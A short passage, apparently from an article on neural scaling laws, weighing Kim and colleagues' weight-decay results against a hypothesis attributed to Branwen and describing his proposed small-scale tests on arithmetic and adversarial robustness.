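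Kim and colleagues' results support one part of the proposal, because strong weight decay let larger networks learn more from the same text, but they count against another part. In their fit at 200 million tokens, a single model with 1.4 billion parameters is within about 0.04 of the loss it would have at infinite size. If that curve continued, making the model 70,000 times larger would barely lower the loss, so Branwen's hypothesis requires much larger models to do better than the curve predicts. Branwen may also overrate grokking, since a network with well-chosen weight decay can sometimes learn a general rule smoothly, without memorising the examples first.

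He proposes tests that need less compute. One is to train small models on arithmetic and score them only on the hardest problems, where memorised tricks fail. If he is right, models trained with his method would be worse than ordinary ones at small sizes but improve faster as they grew, and eventually overtake them. Another is to train a small image network with the same unusual learning rates and see whether it resists adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny changes designed to fool it. Either result would be evidence that a different training method changes the exponent of the scaling law, which none of the savings above has clearly done.
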